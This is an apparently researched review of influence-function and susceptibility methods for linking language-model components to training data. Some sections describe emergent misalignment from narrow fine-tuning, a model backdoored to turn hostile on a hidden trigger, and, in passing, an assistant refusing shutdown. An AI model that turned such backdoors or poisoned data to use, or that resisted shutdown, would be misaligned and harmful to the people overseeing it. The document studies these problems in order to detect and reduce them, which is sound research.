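Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 sentences of this kind. They treated the model as a network of 158 parts with 32,491 connections, and used three versions of attribution patching to find circuits. They report that circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the connections recover at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. However, they also write that the two better versions exceeded 80 per cent with about 800 connections (2.5 per cent of the total), and that the simplest version never reached 60 per cent.

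They conclude from the self-influence scores that the model works through the sentence in stages. The early layers identify the people, the middle layers interpret the verb "gave", and the last layers infer who receives the ring. The scores give this account little support. "Christina" does have the highest score in the first layer. But in the middle layers, "gave" scores about the same as "went" and "to", and in the last layer the names have the lowest scores, about 0.43 compared with 0.50 for "went".

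A more serious problem is that repeated words get identical scores. The task depends on noticing which name appears twice, so the two occurrences of "Amy" play different roles, yet their scores match in every layer. In the three sentences with published scores, only one pair of scores for a repeated word differs (0.480 and 0.489). The scores therefore seem to depend on the word and not on its role in the sentence.

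The layers that stand out also depend on how Zhang and colleagues found the circuit. The table shows scores from the simplest version of attribution patching and from the version that averages gradients, for a sentence in which Andrew gives someone a computer. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Token | Layer 2, simple | Layer 4, simple | Layer 2, averaged | Layer 4, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.055 | 1.507 | 2.505 | 0.131 |
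| Andrew | 0.053 | 1.456 | 2.412 | 0.124 |
| gave | 0.061 | 1.623 | 2.752 | 0.135 |

The peak moves from layer 4 to layer 2 when the circuit changes, and at each peak the comma scores slightly higher than the name. Either column of high scores would mislead a researcher looking for the layer that handles names.

The study has few controls. Zhang and colleagues compared the three circuit-finding methods, but they did not compute scores for a random circuit, remove high-scoring words, or retrain the model without particular sentences. Their results show that researchers can calculate self-influence within a circuit, but not that the scores reveal how the model reasons. The study also did not test whether influence can help find the circuit.

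Even for this task, one of the most studied, the choice of circuit is uncertain. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found that methods largely agree on GPT-2's main components for the task, but one head ranks high with some methods and near the bottom with others, including direct interventions. The methods also consistently rank one backup head low, even though the original analysis included it in the circuit and it appears in all three of the smallest circuits Zhang and colleagues list.

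### When influence is worth the cost

Influence is most useful when the researcher doesn't know what to compare. Attribution patching needs a second prompt, and a component that responds in the same way to both prompts gets a score of zero. The second prompt is easy to write for the question about Mary, but it is much less obvious what to change when an assistant refuses to be shut down. The researcher can get ideas from the most influential texts. These included a computer pleading with its crew and a man close to death, so the researcher might try replacing the AI with a person, or the shutdown with a harmless request, and then use attribution patching on each pair.

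Influence can also help explain why a component exists. Attribution patching might show that a certain head matters whenever the model compares heights, but it can't show whether the model learned the comparison from sports reports, logic puzzles or school textbooks. Influential texts are candidate sources, and retraining can test them. This matters to a developer who wants to change the behaviour by changing the data.

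For most questions about location, reversing the order of the reconstructed procedure would be sensible. The researcher would find candidate components with attribution patching, confirm them with real patching, and only then compute influence through their weights. The influence scan would still require gradients for millions of training texts, but the researcher would no longer need it to choose which components to test.

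## Can influence be computed for a single attention head or feature?

Influence can be computed for a single attention head or feature if the researcher already knows what it does. Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA; Chen et al., 2026) starts with a component that researchers have already found and ranks training texts by how much they would strengthen it. This reverses the 2023 proposal to work down from a model's answer to its components. Other methods compute influence for features, and one can rank features that nobody picked out beforehand.

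### The influence formula for one component

MDA changes the influence formula in two ways. It replaces the log-probability of a completion with a probe, which is a number measuring how well the component does its job, and it lets only the component's own parameters change. Write $m$ for the probe and $\theta_c$ for the parameters of component $c$. The influence of a training sequence $z$ on the component is then

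$$\text{influence}_c(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_c} m^{\top} H_c^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_c} L(z)$$

Here $H_c$ is the curvature matrix for the component's parameters alone. Chen and colleagues approximate it with EK-FAC. A positive score means that training on one more copy of $z$ should make the component perform its function better.

For an induction head, the probe uses sequences in which a block of random tokens repeats. It adds up how much the head's output directly raises the model's scores for the tokens that continue the repetition. Chen and colleagues also studied previous-token heads, the earlier heads that induction heads rely on. For these, the probe is the average attention the head pays to the preceding token in random text.

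An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. Chen and colleagues use all four for induction heads, but only the query and key matrices for previous-token heads. Attention depends on the product of the query and key matrices' outputs, so changing one matrix alters the effect of changing the other. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the curvature of the two matrices together, whereas Grosse and colleagues treated every weight matrix as independent.

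### Removing and repeating influential texts

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short phase early in training, just as models become much better at using earlier context. Chen and colleagues studied this phase in four Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They trained the models from scratch with the official settings and scored every training sample from a period around when each head formed. For the induction head in the smallest model, this period ran from step 1,000 to step 1,999 and contained 1,024,000 samples.

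They then repeated the training with the same data order and random seeds, but discarded the gradients of the most influential samples in some runs and inserted extra copies of those samples in others. The discarded or copied samples made up at most about 10 per cent of those scored, except in the largest model, where the extra copies for the induction head came to 12 per cent.

Removing the influential samples slowed or weakened the growth of induction heads, and repeating them sped it up. Previous-token heads responded in the same way. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. In the two larger models, the induction score at first dropped after the researchers inserted the repeated samples. Chen and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the head had formed earlier. They argue that scores normally fluctuate after their peak, but they show this only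 for the 14-million-parameter model.

The influential samples were highly repetitive, and included XML files, LaTeX, program code, database rows and a text that repeated "Aczg" over and over. Any repetitive text might therefore have worked as well. To test this, Chen and colleagues built a comparison set with the same repeated two- and three-token phrases, and controlled for the texts' entropy and subject area. This set helped the induction head less than the samples chosen by influence. Samples chosen with a simpler probe, which measured only where the head attends, were also less effective. This suggests that the best texts help the head learn what to copy as well as where to attend.

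The main measure of success was also based on attention. It recorded how much the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, which a head could do without improving the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues therefore ablated the head in the 14-million-parameter model at different points in training and measured how much the correct token's score fell. This measure ranked the training runs in the same order, so the changes to the data had altered the head's contribution to predictions as well as its attention pattern.

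In-context learning changed along with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues measured it by how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than over the first 50 tokens. This difference grew when they strengthened the heads and shrank when they suppressed them. Olsson and colleagues had already shown that changing the architecture so that induction heads form at a different time also shifts when in-context learning improves. Chen and colleagues intervened on the data instead, but this doesn't isolate the heads, because repetitive text could also improve in-context learning through other components. They acknowledge that such confounders are possible.

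### One head's data also trains other heads

In the 14-million-parameter model, the three strongest induction heads shared many of their most influential samples with each other, but far fewer with three other, arbitrarily chosen heads. Chen and colleagues also took the 100,000 samples with the highest scores for one induction head and scored them again for every head. The scores were roughly ten times higher for induction heads than for most other heads. Discarding or repeating these samples also changed the other induction heads.

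MDA therefore computes influence for one head but finds texts that teach a function several heads share. This is useful for tracing the function to its training data, but less useful for explaining why one head learned the function and its neighbour did not.

Choosing which head to measure may be even harder in larger models. In the 14-million-parameter model, changing the data moved no head's induction score by more than about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, as if they had taken over its role. A researcher who measured only the weakened head could wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at induction.

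### Why a linear estimate can work while a head is forming

These results seem to conflict with Grosse and colleagues' warning that influence functions cannot model the formation of induction heads. MDA uses the same kind of linear approximation, yet it found texts that affected how fast the heads formed.

Timing may be part of the explanation. Suppose the model's ability to copy equals the strength of the previous-token head times the strength of the induction head, and a training text raises each strength by 0.1. The table shows how the gain in copying ability divides up when both heads start weak and when both are partly formed.

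| Starting strength of each head | Gain from previous-token head alone | Gain from induction head alone | Extra gain from changing both | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

A linear estimate misses the extra gain from changing both heads together. This extra gain is a third of the total gain at the start, but only a thirteenth once the heads are partly formed. If both heads started at zero, the linear estimate would be zero and miss the whole gain.

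*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes the same difficulty and considers how the heads might form anyway. One possibility is that the weights drift randomly until they form a rudimentary pair of heads that work together slightly. Useful circuits then receive gradients that are consistent on average, while the gradients for useless ones cancel out. Influence scores could be used to rank texts by how much they contribute to the consistent gradient, though they can't explain how the first rudimentary pair arose.

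The retraining tests are also weaker than the warning by Grosse and colleagues calls for. They show that certain texts change how fast a head forms, but not that these texts determine whether it forms. The heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen and colleagues removed influential samples or added them. The top 10 per cent of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, so if influence scores measured shares of the head's final strength, removing those samples should have weakened it permanently.

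In a stronger test of the same point, Chen and colleagues discarded the gradients of a random 95 per cent of samples during part of the formation period. The induction score still rose noticeably, so almost no particular text was necessary for the head to keep developing.

The influential samples were spread evenly over the training steps, so the sudden rise in the score did not come from a burst of unusual data. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training, the replacements also worked better than random samples. The researchers suggest that the model gradually accumulates evidence for copying from most of its data, and that repetitive texts provide more of this evidence per sample.

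### Influence through earlier components

In the second row of the table, 0.06 of the 0.13 total gain comes from the previous-token head. MDA leaves this part out when it scores texts for the induction head, because it holds all other parameters fixed. A text that helped an induction head mainly by improving the head that feeds it could therefore rank too low.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They considered summing influence along the whole path, but expected the result to be noisy and to mix effects on the previous-token head with effects on the induction head. Their separate scores for previous-token heads only partly address the limit, because they measure attention to the preceding token and not how much that attention helps an induction head. A researcher could estimate that contribution by keeping the induction probe and letting only the previous-token head's parameters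 change.

### Generating text that strengthens induction heads

Chen and colleagues also used their findings to make new training text. They gave the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 distinct patterns and wrote programs to generate more text with each pattern. They inserted this text into training while the induction heads were forming. The table shows the induction scores at the end of this period.

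| Parameters | Generated samples | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Patterns from the smallest model helped a model more than ten times its size. They worked better than patterns from the 160-million-parameter model's own influential samples, which raised its score only to 0.521. This suggests that researchers could use a small model to find useful data for a larger one. But the table compares the generated text only with ordinary training, so repetitive text written without influence scores might have done just as well.

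In the smallest model, generated samples worked better than natural influential ones when Chen and colleagues inserted 12,500 or 25,000, but worse when they inserted 100,000. They suspect that the generated text's limited set of patterns becomes redundant. In the three models they checked, adding influential data did not measurably harm general language modelling or factual recall.

The causal evidence covers models of up to 160 million parameters. Chen and colleagues also computed influence for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which took 384 GPU-hours for the larger model, but they only inspected the top samples and did not retrain the models. Those samples included alphabetical word lists, episode lists and tables of monthly figures, which repeat a structure more than exact words.

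Their work on SAE features is also preliminary. For two features in Pythia-70M, the top samples contained LaTeX formulas and text with many line breaks, but the researchers did not test these samples by retraining. The method they outline for features lets the SAE's weights change, but the SAE is a separate network, and training the language model never changes its weights. It is unclear, then, what such a score would show about how the language model learned the feature.

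### Influence carried by SAE features

*Correcting Influence* (Yu, Ghosal and Gan, May 2026) proposed dividing the influence of a training text among SAE features instead of tokens. Yu and colleagues object that tokens in a text are correlated, so a token's score also reflects the tokens around it. This is a fair warning about interpretation, and Grosse and colleagues had likewise recommended reading token shares only at the level of sentences or paragraphs. However, the gradient is a sum over tokens however strongly they are correlated, so the split by token does not assume that tokens are independent, as Yu and colleagues claim it does. They also criticise the formula for output-token influence, not the one for the ordinary token share.

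Their method inserts an SAE between two layers of a fine-tuned model, so that the later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity. They hold the earlier layers fixed and compute influence through the later ones. The training gradient in those layers doesn't split into one term per feature, because the features interact there. Yu and colleagues instead estimate how much of the influence depends on each feature's being active. If $r_j$ is the activity of feature $j$ in the training text, its score is

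$$\text{influence}_j(z) \approx r_j\, \frac{\partial\, \text{influence}(z)}{\partial r_j}$$

One backward pass gives these derivatives for all features at once, which made the calculation 10 to 20 times faster than treating each feature separately.

The feature scores may not add up to the text's influence. Suppose the influence equals the product of two features' activities, which are 2 and 3. The influence is then 6, but each feature's score is also 2 × 3 = 6, so the scores add up to 12. Integrated gradients would give each feature 3, which adds up to the correct total, but it takes more compute. Yu and colleagues use only the derivative at the final values, so their scores are better for ranking features than for dividing up a total.

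They tested the rankings on Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, which they had fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions. For each question, they averaged the feature scores over the training examples that passed a first filter, then switched off the top features while the model answered. Switching off as few as 50 to 100 features greatly reduced the score of the correct answer and often changed the model's choice. Switching off the same number of features chosen by activity, by frequency or at random did less damage. When they kept only the top features, those chosen by influence also preserved the original answers best.

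Compared with the layer studies, this is more direct evidence that influence can pick out parts of a model that matter when it runs. But it doesn't show that the training data helped find them. Influence scores include the query gradient, which depends on the features active in the question, whereas none of the alternatives used a gradient. Attribution patching, which uses gradients but no training data, would be a fairer comparison.

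The SAE also changes the model under study. Inserting it reduced accuracy on one set of science questions from 72.8 to 70.4 per cent for the Llama model and from 77.6 to 76.8 per cent for the Qwen model. Yu and colleagues chose the layer partly to limit this loss, so it isn't necessarily the layer that matters most to the answer.

Yu and colleagues did not retrain any models or compare their rankings of training examples with those of other influence methods. To show which words mattered, they highlight the tokens that activate the influential features, but they describe these highlights as derived from the feature scores and less reliable than the scores themselves. In one example, the question is why the Earth's rotation makes the constellation Orion appear to change position. The most influential training example asks when "the Earth rotating on its axis" makes stars appear to move across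 the sky. They present this as a match in concept despite different wording, but both texts mention the Earth's rotation on its axis and movement in the sky, so the example can't show whether the match is in concept or wording.

### Influence on a chosen concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the model's answer with a direction in its activity. The direction can be an SAE feature or a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that detects a concept from a layer's activity. If $v$ is the direction and $a_\ell(x)$ is the activity of layer $\ell$ on a test text $x$, the influence on the concept is

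$$\text{influence}_v(z) = -\,\nabla\!\left(v^{\top} a_\ell(x)\right)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Weights after layer $\ell$ can't affect this activity, so all the influence is in the layers up to $\ell$. The method of Yu and colleagues instead counts only the layers after the SAE, so neither method fully accounts for how a training text affects an answer through a feature. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), an earlier paper on image models, also attributed the predictions of concept probes to training examples, but used a different attribution method.

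When the query is a single answer, influential texts often share its wording but not the behaviour of interest, a problem Kowal and colleagues wanted to avoid. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless examples, and the other half was bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistaken mathematics. Training on such narrow material can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kowal and colleagues used two directions from earlier work as targets, one for an "evil" personality and one for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

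They removed the training examples with the most influence on the chosen direction, fine-tuned again, and had a language model score the answers for the trait. On all four datasets, this reduced the evil trait in Qwen more effectively than ordinary influence functions did. They also trained models on only the most influential examples. With the insecure code, this gave evil scores around ten times as high as training on the full dataset, which scored about 1 out of 100. These retraining tests are good evidence that the method finds data that affect a trait, but they don't show where in the model the trait arises, since the researchers chose the direction and its layer in advance.

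Much faster methods sometimes did as well. If the formula leaves out curvature and ignores how weight changes carry over from one text to another, only the match between the direction and the training gradient at that layer remains. Kowal and colleagues relate this to projection difference, an existing method that measures the difference along $v$ between the activity on the training answer and the activity on the model's own answer. The simplest version, called a vector filter, measures only the activity on the training answer. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the vector filter, 142 with projection difference and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the curvature estimate.

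Projection difference reduced sycophancy in Qwen best on two of the four datasets. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, the vector filter did best overall. A model trained on the 5 per cent of examples that this filter rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its evil score was 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on the full dataset. But the methods that use less compute were less reliable when the training data looked very different from the behaviour under test. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on mistaken mathematics.

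Kowal and colleagues also grouped influential training examples by the SAE features they activate. For a violent answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions produced groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence produced groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The SAE came from a different model, Gemma, and was used only to sort the examples by subject, so its features describe the training data, not the internals of the model under study.

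### Influence on a simplified model of refusal

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (June 2026) tried to attribute a decision that depends on many features at once, namely whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses a request. From an SAE with 12,288 features in layer 10, they kept the 75 whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless requests. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from these features. Each feature's weight is meant to show how strongly it favours refusal.

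To measure the effect of a fine-tuning example, Habibi and colleagues took one gradient step on it and calculated how the regression weights would change. This estimate is simpler than an influence function because it uses no curvature matrix. An example can alter a weight by changing how active the features are or how likely the model is to refuse. Suppose the regression has one feature, one request and no regularisation. If the feature's activity is 1 and the refusal score is 2, the weight is 2. If the gradient step raises the refusal score to 2.2, the weight rises to 2.2. If it instead raises the activity to 1.1, the weight falls to about 1.82, so a weight can change even when the model is just as likely to refuse as before.

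The regression is also a poor model of refusal. On an equal mixture of harmful and harmless requests, its predictions of whether the model would refuse were 69.6 per cent accurate, compared with 68.0 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. It beat the baseline by a wider margin on a set of harmful requests with equal numbers of refusals and other answers, where its accuracy was 63.9 per cent against a baseline of 50.

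Nearly all the largest weights were negative, including those for features that respond to harmful content. Habibi and colleagues attribute this partly to real failures by the model to refuse some requests, such as those that stereotype religious groups. Another explanation is that the regression has no constant term and its predictions lie around −28. Since the features' activities can't be negative, the weights have to be mostly negative, whatever the features detect.

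The method can still reveal odd side effects of training examples. One example consisted of a request for a story about murdering a warthog, followed by a refusal. As expected, it increased the weight of a feature for violent scenes, but it also increased the weight of a feature for descriptions of religious and ethnic groups and lowered that of one for copyright requests. Habibi and colleagues looked for examples that mainly affected unsuitable features, removed them from a set of 200, and fine-tuned the model again. In one version they used a numerical rule to choose which examples to remove, and in the other a person reviewed the flagged examples. The table gives results in per cent for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

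| Fine-tuning data | Correct decisions | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0 | 74 |
| All 200 examples | 79.5 | 97 |
| Some removed by numerical rule | 80.0 | 96 |
| Some removed after human review | 84.0 | 96 |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points from human review is nine more correct decisions out of 200. The reviewed model was still slightly less accurate overall than the original, though it refused many more harmful requests. Habibi and colleagues used only one random seed and did not compare the result with removing random examples. Removing any set of refusals from the fine-tuning data might also have made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests. The improvement therefore isn't yet evidence that the feature weights identified the right examples.

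### Which methods can find an unknown component?

The four methods differ in how much the researcher has to know before computing influence.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What the calculation ranks |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | A component and a probe of its function | Training texts |
| Feature influence (Yu and colleagues) | An answer, a layer and an SAE | Training texts and all the SAE's features |
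| Concept Influence | A direction in one layer | Training examples |
| Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution | A behaviour, a layer and a selected set of features | Training examples and their effects on those features |

Only the method of Yu and colleagues uses influence to search for components the researcher hasn't already chosen, but it can find only features the SAE has learned in a layer the researcher has chosen. It can't find attention heads, or the connections between features in different layers that would make up a circuit. Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution doesn't require a known circuit, but it can't reveal features outside the 75 the researchers selected.

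Concept Influence can work with an unknown feature if another method finds it first. Kowal and colleagues showed this with a small story-writing model they had trained to produce hostile text whenever a hidden trigger appeared. They trained crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn features across several layers, on the model before and after this training and on data with and without the trigger. They picked out the features that had changed most, without using influence or any knowledge of the trigger. These features separated the training examples that had taught the hostile behaviour from the harmless ones with an average precision of up to 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

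MDA could be used similarly to find more components of a known kind. Chen and colleagues took the texts that influenced one induction head and scored their influence on every head in the model. The other induction heads stood out, although this was only a check on the method and the team already knew which heads those were. MDA adds little for induction heads, because measuring attention on repeated text finds them with much less compute. It would be more useful for a function that several components share but that researchers can so far measure in only one of them. Researchers would then need a way to compare components without a separate probe for each, such as checking whether the same training texts influence all of them.

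## Is there another way to measure how a component responds to training data?

Yes, susceptibilities measure how a component, such as an attention head, changes in response to a small shift in the training data, for example towards computer code or legal text. The same measurement applies to every component, so researchers don't need to know what a component does or design a probe for it. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility describes how it responds to a weak magnetic field.

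### From a shift in the data to a covariance

Many settings of the weights close to the trained ones give a low loss. Suppose each setting has a probability that falls as its loss rises, and let $\phi$ be some quantity that depends on the weights. Now mix a small fraction $h$ of new text into the data. The losses change, so the probabilities change, and so does the average of $\phi$. The susceptibility is the rate of this change at $h = 0$:

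$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle \phi \rangle_h = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L)$$

Here $n\beta$ sets how strongly the loss affects the probability of a setting, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the usual data. The second equality holds because the mixture makes settings with an above-average $\Delta L$ less probable. If $\phi$ tends to be high in those settings, its average falls.

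For an attention head, Baker and colleagues define $\phi$ as the rise in the model's overall loss when only that head's weights move away from their trained values. If $\phi$ is large on average, the head's weights can't move far without harming the model's predictions. The susceptibility measures how new data would change this constraint, rather than a particular answer.

If $\phi$ is instead the loss on a query, the formula gives the Bayesian influence function, which is the covariance of losses described earlier. Influence is therefore a special case of susceptibility.

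### Sampling in place of the inverse

Baker and colleagues estimate the covariance using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from the trained weights, each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a random batch, pulls them back towards their trained values and adds random noise. They record the losses during this process, running four chains of 200 steps for each head with the rest of the model frozen.

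This replaces inverting the curvature matrix, because the noise spreads the weights much more widely where the loss is flat than where it is steep. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the sampled parameters would have variances of 0.1 and 10. Since both gradients were 1, these variances are also the contributions to the covariance, and they match the contributions from the influence formula. A pull of strength 0.9 cuts the larger variance to 1, as damping of 0.9 did.

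*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* derives this match in general and shows that the covariance also contains terms that the classical formula leaves out. Susceptibilities depend on these extra terms. At a minimum of the loss, no small change to a head's weights can lower the loss, so the gradient of $\phi$ is zero and the classical influence of every text on $\phi$ would be zero too. The first remaining term depends on the curvature of the overall loss and of the loss on the new text, whereas a layer share depends on gradients. The two measures could therefore rank components quite differently.

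### Positive and negative values for single tokens

The new text can be as small as one token in its context, so each pair of token and head has its own susceptibility. Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and we sample three settings of an induction head's weights. The last two columns show the loss on each possible next word minus the overall loss.

| Setting | Rise in overall loss | "sat" | "ran" |
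|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

The covariance is 0.02 for "sat" and −0.02 for "ran", so the susceptibilities are −0.02 and 0.02. Changes that damage the head make "sat" less likely and "ran" more likely. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as the head expressing a continuation and a positive value as the head suppressing it. They first subtract each head's average susceptibility over all tokens, so a positive value means only that the susceptibility was above that head's average.

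The same token can have a positive or negative value in different contexts. For one induction head, the slash tended to have positive values in web addresses and negative values between alternatives, as in "either/or".

The susceptibility to a whole dataset is the average over its tokens, so large positive and negative values can cancel, as they can in a layer share. On about 163,000 tokens of web text, one head's positive values added up to 128,026 and its negative values to −130,095.

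### Recovering the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues tested the method on a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Earlier ablation studies had established what many of the heads do. The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included code, patents, emails and court opinions, and built a table for each layer with tokens as rows and heads as columns. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table.

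| Pattern | Variation in first layer (%) | Variation in second layer (%) | Main contrast between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34 | 99.14 | Word endings against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83 | 0.39 | Word endings against repeated sequences |
| Third | 0.73 | 0.11 | Closing brackets against other tokens |

The first pattern was nearly the same for every head. The second separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the others. Two of the five are induction heads in the second layer, and the other three are first-layer heads that supply them with information. These five heads tended to express repeated sequences, while the remaining heads suppressed them. The same separation appeared in all four models, which were trained from different random seeds. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so repeated matches in both layers are unlikely to be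 luck.

The third pattern was less clear. It picked out five heads, three of which earlier ablations had linked to closing brackets.

The estimator may explain part of the dominant first pattern. Baker and colleagues calculate one of the averages in the covariance from samples in which all the model's weights vary, not just one head's. That average differs between tokens but is the same for every head, so it adds a common pattern to the whole table.

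The researchers also knew about the induction circuit in advance. Someone who didn't would have had to recognise its importance from a pattern that accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation, although the pattern's second place in the list would have helped.

For two heads and two datasets, Baker and colleagues compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss after ablating the head, and found almost no correlation. So although susceptibilities can group heads that work together, they don't show how much a head contributes to a particular prediction.

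### Influence that changes during training

Susceptibilities and influence breakdowns both describe a model at one point in training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same text can help with a query at one stage of training and hinder it at another.

Their argument starts from degeneracy, the problem noted earlier that many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, which leaves the Hessian without an inverse. Classical theory assumes a single isolated minimum, and more data only narrow the range of plausible weights around it. In a degenerate model, the most probable solution can instead switch abruptly as data accumulate. To a first approximation, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of

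$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $L$ is the loss per example and $\lambda$ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a $\lambda$ that is 10 higher. The simple solution wins until about 9,100 examples, and then the complex one takes over.

Such a switch can greatly change a text's influence. Suppose the switch lowers the loss on a training text by 2 but raises the loss on a query by 1. If the two solutions have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the switch adds $p(1-p) \times 2 \times (-1)$ to the covariance between the two losses. This term is −0.5 when the solutions are equally probable and about −0.02 when one has a probability of 99 per cent. If the covariance within each solution is 0.1, the text is helpful before and after the switch but harmful midway through.

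Lee and colleagues first tested this with a two-layer linear network that learned 15 features of eight living things. The network learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early in training, the dog example helped the network learn about the sparrow because both are animals, but it hindered this later, when the network was learning how mammals and birds differ.

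Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern over time. This agreement is less convincing because the researchers had chosen the sampling settings that best matched retraining, but a separate mathematical derivation gave the same pattern without sampling. They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs (passes through the data), starting at different times. The effect on the cat was greatest around epoch 6,000, when the measured influence also peaked. Around epoch 3,000, the effect had the opposite sign.

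The classical formula with damping showed the same trend when Lee and colleagues applied it throughout training. Degeneracy therefore rules out the undamped formula, but the damped one can still give useful results. Computing influence only at the end of training is the greater risk, whichever method a researcher uses.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In Pythia-14M, Lee and colleagues grouped tokens by their role in the text and measured the average influence between groups. Tokens that completed repeated sequences began to influence each other after about 1,000 training steps. This influence grew over the next 30,000 steps and then declined. Opening and closing brackets and quotation marks had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, but it soon became negative.

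To study induction more closely, Lee and colleagues trained another model of the same size and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence between sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. No two sequences shared any tokens, so they had only the repetition in common. Influence between the second halves rose sharply just after the induction heads began to form, while influence involving the first halves hardly changed. This links the timing of influence to a known mechanism, but they did not retrain a language model to confirm the changes.

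A breakdown computed on the final model can therefore misrepresent how a text helped build a mechanism. In the small network, a calculation late in training would mark the dog as harmful to the sparrow, even though the dog had earlier helped the network learn what animals have in common. Lee and colleagues did not split influence by layer, but when the total influence changes sign, at least one layer's share must have changed. In a study of modular addition, Eichin and colleagues found that the influence of some layers rose and fell during training. A researcher looking for the origin of a mechanism should compute the breakdown at several checkpoints around the time the behaviour appears.

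### Larger models and higher costs

Baker and colleagues have also computed susceptibilities for all 384 attention heads in each of two larger Pythia models, at one checkpoint per model. This cost about $2,000 for the 410-million-parameter model and $5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Every head needs its own sampling run, so the cost grows with the number of components. The researchers don't expect principal component analysis alone to reveal interesting structure in larger models.

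Later papers have built on the method. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses susceptibilities to look for clusters among 780,000 tokens in context, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. *Patterning* (2026) presents susceptibilities as a way to predict how changes in the data would alter a model's internal structure. Because the predicted response is linear, the predicted effect of a mixture of texts is the weighted sum of their separate effects. In principle, a researcher could choose a mixture that strengthens one head while leaving others nearly unchanged.

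*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the approach has also been used on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers.

| | EK-FAC influence | Bayesian influence | Susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the text | Change in an answer | Change in an answer | Change in how the loss constrains a component |
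| Largest model | 52 billion parameters | At least 2.8 billion | 9 billion |
| Cost grows with | Training sequences, plus an initial curvature estimate | Samples of the weights × sequences | Samples of the weights × components |
| Main settings | Damping | Step size, weight on the loss, strength of the pull | Same as Bayesian influence |

Whether sampling is faster than EK-FAC depends on the task. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that EK-FAC was about five times faster on image networks with 2 million parameters. On the largest Pythia models tested, sampling was about a hundred times faster, but this comparison used only 18 queries and 400 training sequences. Sampling runs every sequence through the model once for each sample of the weights, so scanning 10 million sequences with 2,000 samples would take 20 billion forward passes. EK-FAC needs only one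 gradient per sequence, even for many queries.

The same paper tested accuracy by retraining smaller models. Sampling predicted the retraining results about as well as EK-FAC for an image network, but less well for a fine-tuned Pythia-14M.

### How far should the sampled weights move?

The strength of the pull and the weight on the loss determine which nearby settings count, so changing them changes the quantity being measured. Results for the image network were stable over a wide range of values, and Lee and colleagues saw similar trends in Pythia-14M with the few combinations they tried. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of these values on susceptibilities is poorly understood.

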